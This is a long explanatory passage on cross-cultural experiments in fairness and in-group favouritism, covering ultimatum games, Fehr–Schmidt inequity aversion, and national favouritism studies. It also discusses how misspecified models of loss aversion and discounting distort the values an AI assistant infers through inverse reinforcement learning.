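Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. The average offer was 40 per cent of the sum, and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. Offers did not differ significantly between regions of the world, but rejection rates did. Responders in Asia rejected more often than Americans, and those in the eastern United States more often than those in the west.

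Proposers differ between societies, but regional averages can hide this. The analysis had too few results to compare single countries, so its "Asia" combines Japan, Indonesia, Mongolia and Papua New Guinea, and its "South America" includes both the Aché, who offered 48 per cent on average, and the Machiguenga, who offered 26. The average of those two figures is 37 per cent, a typical offer that hides the gap between them. More than a third of the results also came from the United States.

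The meta-analysis is more useful for showing how much the method matters. In some experiments, responders state the lowest offer they would accept before they see the real one. This raised the rejection rate by about 13 percentage points, which is almost as much as the overall average rejection rate. If two countries were tested with different methods, researchers could easily mistake the effect of the method for a cultural difference. Larger sums reduced rejections but had only a small effect on the share offered.

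Oosterbeek and colleagues also tested whether seven national measures, including individualism, trust, income and inequality, explained the differences. Only respect for authority had a clear link, with lower offers in countries where it was stronger. Since they tested all seven against both offers and rejections, this link could well be due to chance.

They mainly criticised earlier work for usually testing only one city per country. Roth's team found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, but a later study by Nancy Buchan and colleagues found the reverse. Without data from several cities in each country, nobody can tell whether such differences are between countries or only between the cities tested.

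### Villages that differ as much as peoples

The same complaint applies to small-scale societies. In 2011 the anthropologists Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace reported results from a public goods game played in 16 villages of one people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. Players in this game can put money into a common fund, which grows and is then shared equally among everyone, whether or not they contributed. Villages differed about as much as whole societies had in earlier studies. Part of the variation was associated with people's age and the size of their social networks. Lamba and Mace argued that researchers who studied only one community per people had mistaken the effects of local circumstances for those of culture.

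Henrich's team found signs that offers vary between communities within the same society. Among the Tsimane, a person's village was the best predictor of their offer, though the village's distance from the market town made no difference. Hadza in the biggest camp offered 40 per cent of the stake and those in smaller camps offered 27 per cent, even though people move freely between camps.

In a published reply, Henrich and several co-authors maintained that culture accounts for variation in these games. Their earlier data offer some support. In one Ecuadorian community, the Achuar and Quichua intermarry and were paired at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same pool of responders, yet the Achuar offered 43 per cent and the Quichua 25. Local circumstances can hardly explain a gap between neighbours, although the estimate is rough because there were only 29 pairs. Lamba and Mace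 answered that researchers need to measure variation at several levels, which seems right whether or not culture explains the variation.

Chance also produces differences between small groups. Offers among the Machiguenga had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. With that spread, if five villages had the same true average and 14 proposers each, the highest and lowest village means would still typically be about 9 points apart. For 15 societies with 21 proposers each, the gap would be about 11 points. The actual gap between Lamalera and the Quichua is 32 points, far more than chance would produce. Smaller gaps between villages should be interpreted more cautiously, although Lamba and Mace found statistically significant differences.

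For a value learner, the dispute about causes matters less than the choice of group. A prior based on the Hadza as a whole would overestimate offers in the small camps by about 6 points and underestimate them in the big camp by about 7. Even knowing the right group helps little in predicting an individual's offer, because group membership accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in offers across the 15 societies.

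### A formula for disliking inequality

To use these results, a learner needs a choice model that includes fairness. The best-known candidate is the inequity-aversion model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. In a two-player game, someone who receives x while the other player receives y has a utility of

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

α measures how much she minds having less than the other player, and β how much she minds having more. They are unrelated to the α and β of prospect theory and discounting. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. A person with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar of her own to reduce her lead by a dollar.

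Suppose a responder is offered 20 out of 100. If she accepts, she is 60 behind, so her utility is 20 − 60α. If she rejects, both players get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore rejects if α is above 20/60, or one third. Now suppose the offer is 60. Accepting puts her 20 ahead, for a utility of 60 − 20β, so she rejects only if β is above 3. The same calculation gives a threshold for every offer:

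| Offer out of 100 | She rejects it if |
|---|---|
| 10 | α is above 0.13 |
| 20 | α is above 0.33 |
| 30 | α is above 0.75 |
| 40 | α is above 2 |
| 60 | β is above 3 |
| 80 | β is above 1.33 |
| 100 | β is above 1 |

The model works reasonably well for low offers. Students reject offers of 20 per cent about half the time, so a typical student has an α of about a third. Most Machiguenga accepted offers of around 15 per cent, which implies an α below about 0.21. The two populations differ in the size of α, and a learner with a wide enough prior on α could adjust to either.

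The Au and Gnau rejected offers above half nearly as often as offers below it. Fehr and Schmidt's original model keeps β below 1, and no such β can explain rejecting any offer above half, so a learner using that model would have to treat every such rejection as a mistake. More data from the Gnau would only make the learner more confident that they make a lot of mistakes.

Letting β rise above 3 creates new difficulties. If β still cannot exceed α, then α must also be above 3, and anyone who rejects 60 should also reject everything below about 43. A proposer with such a β would never keep more than half, yet the most common offer among the Au was 30 per cent. The weighting that Costa-Gomes and Zauner used cannot explain a responder who accepts an equal split but rejects 60. If she values an offer at x − wy, where w is the negative weight on the proposer's earnings, she accepts the equal split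 only if w is below 1 and rejects 60 only if w is above 1.5.

Henrich and colleagues suggest an explanation based on gift-giving customs, which has little to do with inequality. In Au and Gnau villages, as in much of Melanesia, accepting a gift creates a strong obligation to repay it, perhaps at a bad time or in the form of political support. Unpaid debts lower a person's status, so people often refuse large gifts they did not ask for. Nobody could have called in a debt from an anonymous game, but people who grew up with this custom may still have been wary of large offers.

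A model of why someone refuses a generous offer needs a term for the burden of an obligation. If accepting 60 feels to her like taking on a debt of 70, refusing is sensible, and she may not mind being ahead at all. An assistant that inferred a very large β (aversion to being ahead) might give away her money to make her more equal to others, when she only wanted to avoid owing anyone.

People also reject offers above half outside Papua New Guinea. Güth and Kocher note that researchers consistently find a few who do, and *Why People Reject Advantageous Offers* (2004) analyses the same behaviour in a video experiment in China. The motives may well differ from place to place, so adding a debt term for everyone would repeat the error of applying one society's motives to all.

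The formula also doesn't account for the effect of stakes. If the sum is ten times larger, both the money and the inequality grow tenfold, so the formula predicts the same decision. But in the meta-analysis, responders rejected less often when the sums were larger.

### Punishing generous players

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported behaviour that fits the model even less well. Students in 16 cities played a repeated public goods game in groups of four. After each round, players saw what the others had contributed and could spend tokens to punish them. Each token spent took three from the target.

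People in every city punished those who contributed little. In some cities, people also punished those who had contributed more than the punisher had. Punishing high contributors was rare in Boston and common in Muscat, and some groups of students punished them as much as low contributors. Where this was common enough, the option to punish no longer increased contributions. It was more common in countries where the rule of law and norms against things like tax evasion were weaker.

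A generous player usually earns less than the person who punishes her, because both receive the same payout from the fund and the generous player has put more in. If we consider only these two players, the punisher gives up 1 token and moves 2 tokens further ahead, so the punisher's utility changes by −1 − 2β. Punishing is worthwhile only if β is below −0.5, which means that the punisher enjoys being ahead. Rejecting an offer of 60 required a β above 3, so no single value of β can explain both choices.

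Some players may have punished out of revenge. Players did not know who had punished them, but those who had contributed little could reasonably suspect the high contributors. Other players may dislike people who make them look stingy. These motives call for different responses from an assistant. If a user is retaliating, the assistant might help her settle the dispute, but a user who resents generosity in general may not want the assistant to arrange a charity collection at her office. A record of whom a user punished would not be enough to tell these motives apart.

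### Which inequalities people consider fair

In a standard ultimatum game, neither player has earned the money. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which players had to buy or earn their roles. In one, players bid for their roles in an auction, and proposers paid about twice as much as responders. Hardly any proposers then split the money equally, and they offered about a third instead. Proposers who had won their role by doing well in a quiz also shared less than usual.

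Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen, Erik Sørensen and Bertil Tungodden studied the same question in *Fairness Across the World*, with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Participants decided whether to redistribute real earnings between two workers, one of whom had received everything. That worker had either been lucky or done the job better, depending on the version, and in some versions redistribution reduced the total. Participants had no money of their own at stake, so their choices show what they consider fair more directly than offers in an ultimatum game, which a responder can reject.

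People cared much more about the source of the inequality than about the cost of redistribution. But countries differed considerably in how much inequality people accepted, especially inequality due to luck. The study used large general-population samples, so the differences cannot be the result of comparing students in one country with villagers in another.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot represent any of this, because its only inputs are the two final amounts. It assigns a 60–40 split the same utility whether the larger share came from a coin toss or from an extra day's work. Suppose an assistant learns from windfall games that its user insists on equal splits, and then equally divides the pay for a job on which she worked six hours and a colleague four. If she thinks pay should reflect effort, she will find the division unfair. The assistant needs to know how much work each person did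 and whether she thinks that matters, and her view depends partly on where she lives.

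## In-group favouritism across nations

In most of the fairness games, players knew nothing about the other player, so their choices can't show whether they would have treated a cousin, a neighbour or a foreigner differently. Researchers who study in-group favouritism tell participants which group the other person belongs to, then compare how participants treat members of their own group (the in-group) and members of another (the out-group).

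### Minimal groups and money games

People may favour a real group because its members have helped them before or could help them later. To remove such reasons, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues created meaningless groups in experiments published in the early 1970s. They sorted people by trivial preferences in art, for example, then asked them to allocate rewards to others. Participants still favoured their own group. *Is in-group bias culture-dependent?* (Fischer and Derham, 2016) lists the conditions for such a "minimal" group: members never meet, membership is anonymous, the sorting has no logical connection with the task, and a participant's choices affect the groups but not the participant.

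Some participants in minimal group experiments may favour a meaningless group because they think group members are supposed to, so their favouritism does not prove an instinct. Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reviewed the factors that researchers had varied in these experiments since 1970 and found the strongest evidence for priming norms, which means reminding people of a social rule before they choose.

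In money games, favouritism usually has a cost, because participants give away money they could keep. The effect is the difference between what a person gives an insider and what she gives an outsider. If she also chooses an amount for a stranger whose group she doesn't know, researchers can split that difference in two:

insider − outsider = (insider − stranger) + (stranger − outsider)

Suppose one woman gives 5 units to an insider, 4 to a stranger and 4 to an outsider, while another gives 5, 5 and 4. Both show favouritism of 1 unit, but compared with what they give a stranger, the first gives her own group more while the second gives the other group less. This distinction holds only if participants don't assume that the stranger belongs to their own group. Giving less is also milder than doing harm, and researchers can study harm only if players can take other people's money or pay to reduce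 it. *How Parochialism and Altruism Shape Our Conflict Behavior*, published by the Max Planck Institute in 2025, describes a new instrument that measures helpfulness and favouritism independently, tested on more than 1,100 people, including football fans and party supporters.

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, pooled 212 experiments in which people could give something up to benefit others. When the same people made choices about both their own group and another group, they gave more to insiders, by an average of 0.27 standard deviations (d = 0.27). If gifts to both groups follow bell curves with that standard deviation, a random gift to an insider is larger than a random gift to an outsider about 58 per cent of the time. The effect came from favouring insiders rather than treating outsiders worse, and it was as large for hypothetical money as for real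 money. It was stronger when both players knew each other's group, which suggests that people partly respond to what they expect from the other player.

### The 42-nation study

Romano and colleagues tested whether people favour their compatriots in 42 nations with about 73 per cent of the world's population. In December 2018, each of the 18,411 participants played the ten-unit giving game from the first section with 12 partners: four compatriots, four foreigners and four people of unstated nationality. Each unit was worth two and a half minutes of average pay in the participant's country. Half of the decisions were private, and the researchers published the other half online under pseudonyms.

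People gave more to compatriots than to the other partners (d = 0.22). The difference was positive in all 42 nations and statistically significant in 39. As in the meta-analysis, it reflected extra generosity to compatriots rather than a penalty for foreigners. The table shows eight of the nations.

| Nation | Average share given to all partners | Favouritism towards compatriots (d) |
|---|---|---|
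| Bolivia | 49% | 0.15 |
| United States | 48% | 0.23 |
| Venezuela | 47% | 0.44 |
| Peru | 44% | 0.05 |
| Nigeria | 41% | 0.06 |
| Germany | 40% | 0.20 |
| China | 36% | 0.38 |
| Japan | 34% | 0.16 |

Romano and colleagues conclude that favouritism varies very little between nations. Its standard deviation was 1.25 among people in the same nation and only 0.13 between nations, so differences between nations account for about 1 per cent of the variance. That share ranged from 7 to 13.5 per cent for the six preferences in the Global Preference Survey. An assistant could therefore infer almost nothing from a user's nationality about how much she favours her compatriots.

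The average effect is small, so the differences between nations look larger relative to it. Favouritism in Venezuela is twice the average, while in Peru it is less than a quarter of the average. Most national samples have about 400 people, so chance accounts for some of that range but probably not all of it.

Several theories predict where favouritism will be strong. In one, people who can rely on courts and officials have less need to stick with their own group. Others are based on kinship, religion, infectious disease or how easily people can form new relationships. Romano and colleagues tested these theories and found that none of the following predicted favouritism: rule of law, government effectiveness, the intensity of kinship norms, historical exposure to the Western church, religiosity, church attendance, disease or relational mobility. Culturally close nations were also no more alike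 in their favouritism than culturally distant ones. With 42 nations and so little variation to explain, the study could have missed modest links. But it did find links between some of these factors and general generosity. For example, people gave more to everyone in nations where new relationships are easier to form, and less where infectious disease was historically common.

Another theory is that people favour their own group to protect their reputation within it. If so, they should do it mainly when others can see their decisions. Publishing the decisions made people slightly more generous, but equally so towards all partners. This is a fairly weak test, because the decisions were published under pseudonyms, each made of two letters and two numbers, that nobody could trace to a person.

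#### Caring more or expecting more

Participants also expected more generosity from compatriots, and those expectations were linked to favouritism. According to the review *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, researchers don't know how much favouritism in economic games reflects concern for insiders' welfare and how much reflects beliefs about how insiders will behave.

A value learner needs to know whether people favour compatriots because they care more about them or because they expect more from them. Suppose a woman gives whatever she expects to receive. She expects 5 units from a compatriot and 4 from a foreigner, so she gives 5 and 4, though she cares about them equally. If her assistant learned that a particular foreign partner would give 5, it should give 5 on her behalf. An assistant that had attributed her choices to concern for compatriots would still give 4. In their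 statistical model, Romano and colleagues estimated the effect through expectations at 0.06, compared with 0.29 for the whole effect, so expectations may explain part of favouritism but probably not most of it.

### Minimal groups in different countries

Fischer and Derham combined 269 samples from 18 societies, with 21,266 participants. They included both minimal and real groups, and measured favouritism through ratings of group members as well as allocations of money. The average effect was 0.37 on a scale close to a correlation, or a d of about 0.75. That is roughly three times the effect in the money games, perhaps because people can rate their own group highly without giving up any money.

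Differences between societies accounted for 8.75 per cent of the variation in results. The effect was 0.23 in the United Kingdom and 0.46 in the United States, the two countries with the most data, although they are often considered culturally close. But researchers in different countries had studied different groups, and 71 per cent of the variation between societies disappeared once Fischer and Derham took account of a group's status and whether it was real or artificial. Much of the apparent cultural difference may therefore come from the choice of experiment. Data are also sparse outside a few countries. British and American samples make up 57 per cent of the total, and only two samples come from Africa.

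In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) avoided that problem by running the same experiment in every country. They sorted 1,850 people into groups using a colour identification task and had each person compete for a bonus against a member of the other group. Participants then repeatedly chose between keeping as much money as possible and giving up a little so that another player would get much more.

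Favouritism appeared in every country, but its size varied widely. Overall, the odds of the generous choice were 4.57 times as high for insiders as for outsiders. At that ratio, someone who is generous to outsiders 20 per cent of the time would be generous to insiders 53 per cent of the time. The effect may be so large because the competition gave the groups some meaning. People who were more generous in general also discriminated more between the two groups, so an assistant should not assume that a generous user is impartial.

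Findings conflict on which national characteristics predict in-group favouritism. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found more favouritism where government was less effective, religion more important and culture more individualistic, though they had predicted the opposite for religion and individualism. Romano and colleagues found that neither government effectiveness nor religiosity predicted favouritism. Fischer and Derham found no overall effect of individualism, but they did find more favouritism in societies that are less comfortable with uncertainty. None of these results is firm enough to justify adjusting a value-learning prior country by country.

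The Psychological Science Accelerator plans to recruit more than 200 people in each of more than 50 nations for a larger test, *PSA008*, comparing how much they favour a minimal group, a first cousin and a compatriot. Its researchers predict that the minimal-group effect will appear in every society but vary in size. The comparison would show whether people who favour a meaningless group also favour their relatives and compatriots, which matters if designers want to use laboratory results to predict behaviour towards real people.

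### How far concern reaches

Research on kinship suggests much larger differences between societies. In *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, Enke (2019) used an atlas of 1,311 ethnic groups to score how tightly each group bound its members into extended families before industrialisation. A group scores higher if its members live in extended families, if couples live with parents after marriage, and if it has lineages and localised clans.

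For 61 of the groups, ethnographic records also show how acceptable people found violence against fellow members and against outsiders. Enke treated the gap between the two as a measure of favouritism. This gap was more than one standard deviation larger at the tight end of the kinship scale than at the loose end. Accepting violence against outsiders is very different from giving a foreigner one unit less, and 61 groups is a small sample. But Enke found a similar pattern in modern surveys. People from societies with a history of tight kinship show a larger gap between their trust in people close to them and their trust in outsiders. They also give more weight to communal values, such as loyalty, relative to universal ones.

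In Enke's account, people in tight-kinship societies maintain cooperation through loyalty, shame and revenge, while people in loose-kinship societies rely more on guilt and on punishing wrongs done to others. Enke does not treat the first group as less moral. A learner with a single scale for "concern for others" could easily rate someone as selfish because she does little for strangers, even if she makes large sacrifices for her relatives.

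In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling about 64,000 people in 60 countries to measure how far people's concern for others extends. Respondents divided a hypothetical $1,000, adjusted for national income, between two other people. In some questions, one recipient was a random stranger from the respondent's country and the other was a relative, friend, neighbour, or someone of the respondent's religion or ethnicity. Another question paired a compatriot with someone from anywhere in the world. The questions specified that both recipients had the same standard of living.

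These answers translate easily into a choice model. Let w_I be the weight a person gives to an insider's welfare and w_S the weight she gives to a stranger's. If the benefit of money grows with its logarithm, so that doubling a sum always adds the same amount of welfare, she will give the insider this share:

share = w_I / (w_I + w_S)

The average answer was close to $630 for the insider and $370 for the stranger. Someone who splits the money this way weighs the insider's welfare 1.7 times as heavily as the stranger's. Strangers received about 26 per cent of the money in China, India and Israel, and 46 per cent in Ethiopia. An individual who chose those splits would weigh the insider's welfare about 2.8 times as heavily in the first case and 1.2 times in the second.

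Country explained 8.4 per cent of the variation in these scores. About 27 per cent of respondents split the money equally on average, 60 per cent gave more but not everything to insiders, and 6 per cent gave insiders everything. The remaining 7 per cent gave slightly more to strangers.

Some answers appeared to be reversed. Among people who gave strangers up to half of the money, those who gave more were also more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month. Among people who gave strangers more than half, those who gave more were less likely to have done so. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many of these respondents or their interviewers had mixed up the two recipients, and they swapped the answers of 6.8 per cent of the sample. This is a small real-world example of the minus-sign problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The allocations alone could not show which recipient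 a person favoured, so the researchers had to use other behaviour and assume that it should agree with the allocations.

The recipients in this survey do nothing in return, so respondents cannot be favouring insiders because they expect them to be more generous. Telling respondents that both recipients were equally good people made no significant difference. When the researchers asked people to do what was morally right, the average share for insiders fell by only 0.6 percentage points. So most people who favour insiders seem to think it is right to do so, though an assistant does not have to agree.

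Kinship helps to explain the national differences, but only once income is taken into account. Among countries with similar incomes, people shared less with strangers in those with a history of tighter kinship (a correlation of −0.42). Without the income adjustment, the correlation was −0.18 and not statistically significant. Contrary to a popular theory, people in rich Western countries were not unusually universalist. In those countries, graduates shared more with strangers than non-graduates did, but in poorer countries they shared less.

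### A common tendency with local boundaries

In both the survey and the 42-nation study, people favoured insiders almost everywhere, but the results differ on how much this varies between countries. The fact that the game covered only nationality does not fully explain the difference, because in the survey the split between a compatriot and a foreigner varied between countries slightly more than the splits involving family, friends and other domestic groups.

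The game measures how group membership changes what people will sacrifice, while the survey measures how they rank others when their own interests are not involved. A woman who gives a compatriot twice the weight of a foreigner, but herself far more than either, might keep all ten units in the game every time and so show no favouritism. In the survey she can't keep anything, so she would give the compatriot $667 and the foreigner $333. Countries can therefore be similar on one measure and different on the other. China shows strong favouritism in both and Nigeria shows little in either, but India has average favouritism in the game and is among the least universalist countries in the survey.

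How much people favour their own group also depends on which groups are being compared. People in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East were relatively even-handed between groups within their own country, while Western Europeans were especially even-handed between compatriots and foreigners. The two kinds of even-handedness correlated at only 0.32 across individuals, so a learner could predict little about how a user treats foreigners from how she treats different groups within her own country.

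Fischer and Derham found that people in societies with less emphasis on personal autonomy showed more favouritism when the groups were real. This fits the idea that people there care more about groups they already belong to than about groups invented in a laboratory.

People in different countries tend to favour the same kinds of in-groups. In 55 of the 60 countries in the universalism survey, people favoured family more than any other group, and in 42 they put friends second. Shared religion and ethnicity mattered less on average. Countries differ more in how quickly concern declines beyond close relationships. The survey used a fixed list of groups, so it could not measure the importance of a clan, caste or home village that wasn't on the list.

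People sometimes cooperate no more with members of their own real-life group than with outsiders. *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* reports an experiment in which people in a mentoring programme could cooperate with someone from their own centre or another one. Sixty-eight per cent of participants treated both alike, 16 per cent favoured their own centre and 16 per cent favoured the other.

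People also treat some foreigners better than others. The University of Cologne summarises a 2025 experiment in 25 nations in which people were more generous towards foreigners whose culture and national stereotypes resembled their own. In *Macro-Economic Inequality and National Stereotypes in 45 Non-Western Countries* (2026), participants rated Western Europeans as more competent than their own compatriots. This is a belief about ability rather than a measure of generosity, but it shows that people don't rate their own group higher in every respect. An assistant would be confusing such beliefs with a user's values if it inferred that she cares little about foreigners because she hired a local plumber, or cares a lot about them because she bought a German car.

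### What a learner can assume in advance

The evidence supports a choice model with separate weights for different people's welfare, and a prior that users usually give more weight to people close to them than to strangers. The model can also start with the assumption that family comes first. Both assumptions should be open to revision, because about a quarter of people in the universalism survey treated insiders and strangers equally. A realistic prior would put perhaps 25 per cent of its probability on equal weights and most of the rest on moderate favouritism, with a little on extreme favouritism and on favouring outsiders.

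The size of the weights has to come largely from the user's own choices, because knowing the user's country narrows the learner's prior very little. Country explains 8.4 per cent of the variation in the survey's measure of universalism, so learning the user's country would shrink the standard deviation of the prior on that measure by only about 4 per cent. For favouritism in the 42-nation game, the standard deviation would shrink by about half of one per cent.

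The learner also has to find out which groups matter to the user. A profile may list her nationality but leave out her congregation, her clan and the village where she grew up. If she regularly sends money to people from that village, a model that includes only family and nationality can't easily explain the payments. It would help to ask her whom she feels responsible for and to observe whom she helps when they can't repay her.

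Everyday choices are harder to interpret than choices in the survey because the recipients' circumstances differ. A man who sends $200 a month to his sister and nothing to a charity may care much more about his sister than about strangers. He may also know that she is behind on her rent and doubt that the charity spends its money well. The learner could separate these explanations by observing what he does when his sister is comfortable and a stranger he trusts is in obvious need.

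## What a wrong assumption does to the inferred values

A learner that assumes the wrong λ or the wrong discount rate can still predict a person's choices well, because an error in its estimate of their values can cancel out the wrong assumption. The error does harm when the learner uses that estimate to make a different kind of choice. Two invented examples, based on the formulas for loss aversion and discounting, show how large the mistakes can be.

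### The price of a day off

A woman has next Friday off. Her employer offers her a coin toss in which she wins $90 if it lands heads and has to work that Friday if it lands tails. She is indifferent between accepting and declining. If every dollar counts the same, 90 = λ × v, where λ is her loss-aversion coefficient and v is the dollar value she places on the day off, so v = 90/λ.

Her assistant assumes a λ of 2.25 and infers that the day is worth $40. The employer then offers to buy the day for $60, and the assistant accepts. Whether this was a good trade depends on her real λ:

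| Her real λ | What the day is worth to her | Result of selling it for $60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | $40 | She gains $20 |
| 1 | $90 | She loses $30 |
| 0.8 | $112.50 | She loses $52.50 |

If her λ is 1, the assistant will make this mistake at any price between $40 and $90. It would rightly refuse $30 and rightly accept $100, so how much harm a wrong λ does depends on how often offers fall between the assumed value and the true one. The opposite error is also possible. If her λ is 3, the day is worth only $30, and the assistant would turn down a $35 offer that she would be glad to take.

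In the table, the assistant leaves loss aversion out of the sale itself, perhaps because it treats loss aversion as an error to correct. If it counted the sale as a loss, it would weigh the day at 2.25 × $40, or $90, and refuse the $60. With a real λ of 1, that is the right decision, because the error from the wrong λ cancels out. But suppose the employer offers her either a $60 bonus or an extra day off. Neither is a loss, so the error doesn't cancel out, and the assistant takes the $60 although she would value the day at $90.

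### A bicycle in a year

Now suppose she has no preference between $100 today and a bicycle that will arrive in 12 months. If she discounts hyperbolically, the bicycle is worth 100 × (1 + 12k) dollars to her once she has it, where k is her monthly discounting parameter. With a k of 0.1 that is $220, and with a k of 0.02 it is $124.

A shop offers the same bicycle today for $180. An assistant that assumes a k of 0.1 buys it and expects her to be $40 better off. If her k is really 0.02, she is $56 worse off. If the assistant instead assumed 0.02 and her k were really 0.1, it would pass up a bicycle that she would gladly have bought.

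This error grows with the delay. If she had been indifferent between $100 today and a bicycle in one month, the two values of k would have given values of $110 and $102 for the bicycle, a difference that would rarely matter. For a delay of 24 months, they give $340 and $148.

The shape of the discount curve matters too. Suppose her k is 0.1, and the assistant uses an exponential curve that matches hers exactly at 12 months. It will value the bicycle correctly at $220. But if she were indifferent between $100 now and an item due in 24 months, the assistant would value that item at $484 instead of $340. If the item were due in three months, the assistant would value it at $122 instead of $130. A designer who checked the model only at 12 months would miss both errors.

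### How much error can inference tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no model of human choice will be entirely correct outside very narrow settings. They therefore ask whether a mostly accurate model is enough to infer mostly accurate values. It is enough in the two examples above, because only one number is unknown. If λ is 5 per cent too high, the inferred value of the day is about 5 per cent too low. In larger problems, an equally small error in the model can cause a larger error in the inferred values.

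Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies to tasks in which people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed choices, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts in every situation, but whose values are so far from the inferred ones that the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

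The proof constructs such a person by changing behaviour at exactly the actions the learner saw. In one example, people pick a number between 0 and 1, and their values determine which end they prefer. People with one extreme set of values are also a billion times more drawn to a tiny interval around the number in the data. The learner's model leaves out this quirk, so it misses the extreme values. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, which seems fair, since the quirk has to match the data.

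Their encouraging result limits the average error:

average squared error in values ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. c reflects how quickly the fit to the choices worsens as the values move away from the best-fitting set. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error. The result requires, roughly, that raising an option's value never makes someone who already prefers it switch to another. The paper includes a simple navigation task in which this condition fails.

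For a wrong discount rate, Hong and colleagues also show that

D ≤ 2AR × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where A is the number of available actions, R is the largest possible reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and real discount factors per step. This guarantee is weak for patient people. With five actions, a largest reward of 1, an assumed factor of 0.99 and a real one of 0.95, D could be as high as 800. A model with a D of 800 would treat the person's actual choices as practically impossible, so the formula rules out very little here.

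#### Which mistakes are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines exactly when a wrong model of how people choose still leads to the right values. One standard model assumes that people always choose optimally, and any error in that assumption can lead to the wrong values. Another assumes that people choose better options more often. It still identifies the best course of action if the person's most frequent choice in every situation is the best one for them, whatever the pattern of their other choices. To rank all the possible courses of action correctly, it can be wrong only about the amount of random error in the person's choices.

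Loss aversion differs from this kind of random error because it shifts choices consistently in one direction. A person with a λ of 2 will usually refuse an even chance of winning $30 or losing $20. If the designers regard loss aversion as a mistake, her most frequent choice is the wrong one, and the guarantee does not apply to her.

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate either, and a nearly correct rate need not lead to nearly correct values. Skalse and Abate expected that it would in their 2022 paper, when they counted the inferred values as either right or wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the distance between two sets of values on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both sets rank every course of action in the same order. However small the error in the discount rate, they could not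 guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they consider very large.

Suppose, for example, that the learner assumes next month counts 0.98 times as much as this month, when the woman's real factor is 0.99. The learner could add to its account of her values a pleasure worth $98,000 when she enters some situation and a pain worth $100,000 when she leaves it a month later, whatever she does next. At 0.98 the two cancel exactly, so adding them doesn't change the learner's predictions and no data can rule them out. But at her real factor of 0.99, the pair would be worth −$1,000, and the error would grow in proportion to the two amounts.

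Nobody has values like that, and designers could exclude them in advance. Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions might avoid some of their negative results, but the designers would have to be sure they had not also excluded the person's real values.

The two teams disagree partly about how to measure error. Hong and colleagues use the distance between the numbers that describe the values. Skalse and Abate object that if all the numbers are small, two sets of values can be very close on this measure and still rank every option in opposite orders. They also criticise the assumption that only one set of values fits the data best. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. The results are still compatible, because Skalse and Abate show that a slightly wrong model comes with no general guarantee, while Hong and colleagues show that better models should usually help when the possible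 values are suitably limited. This gives designers of an assistant a reason to keep the list of possible values short and plausible.

#### When even the right discount curve is not enough

Knowing how someone discounts is not always enough to work out a more patient plan for them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits of exercise have a reward of 30 one step after that. A reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value.

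Before the person joins, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the plan looks worthwhile. Once they are at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home, and someone who foresees this never joins.

Suppose a second person discounts in the same way, but the benefits are worth only 5 to her. She also never joins. An assistant correcting for present bias might plan without discounting. Exercise would then be worth 13 to the first person and −12 to the second, so they need opposite advice even though they behave identically.

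This version of the example assumes that neither of them makes random mistakes, but Skalse and Abate's theorem also covers people who do. It applies in nearly every decision problem with a definite end, whenever the person's own discounting and the discounting in the new plan treat the first step differently. To remove someone's present bias, an assistant therefore needs other evidence, such as what the person says about the plan. Skalse and Abate leave the same analysis of prospect theory, and so of λ, to future work.

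### Experiments with simulated people

Researchers mostly test these questions on simulated people because, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality*, they can't check whether a learner has inferred a real person's values correctly unless they already know those values. They could infer them from the person's behaviour or statements, but only by making the same kind of assumption they wanted to test.

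Chan and colleagues simulated people with biases including short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting and loss aversion, in small random decision problems with 64 possible sets of values. They scored the learner by the probability it gave the true set. When a learner assumed that a biased person was rational apart from random errors, it often scored worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. If all 64 sets start out equally likely, keeping the prior gives the true set a probability of 1 in 64, while a learner that becomes confident of a wrong set can give the true one far less.

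Biased behaviour can also be more informative than rational behaviour, if the learner has the right model of the bias. In a driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged between two cars in much the same way whether or not they cared about speed, so the learner could infer almost nothing about which of four sets of values they had. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, while one who cared less merged normally. The short-sighted drivers' behaviour gave the learner about half the information it needed to identify their values.

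In the random problems, every bias that Chan and colleagues tested except loss aversion helped in this way at some strength. Loss aversion may be the exception because a strong aversion to losses can make people with different values act alike, as in the voucher example.

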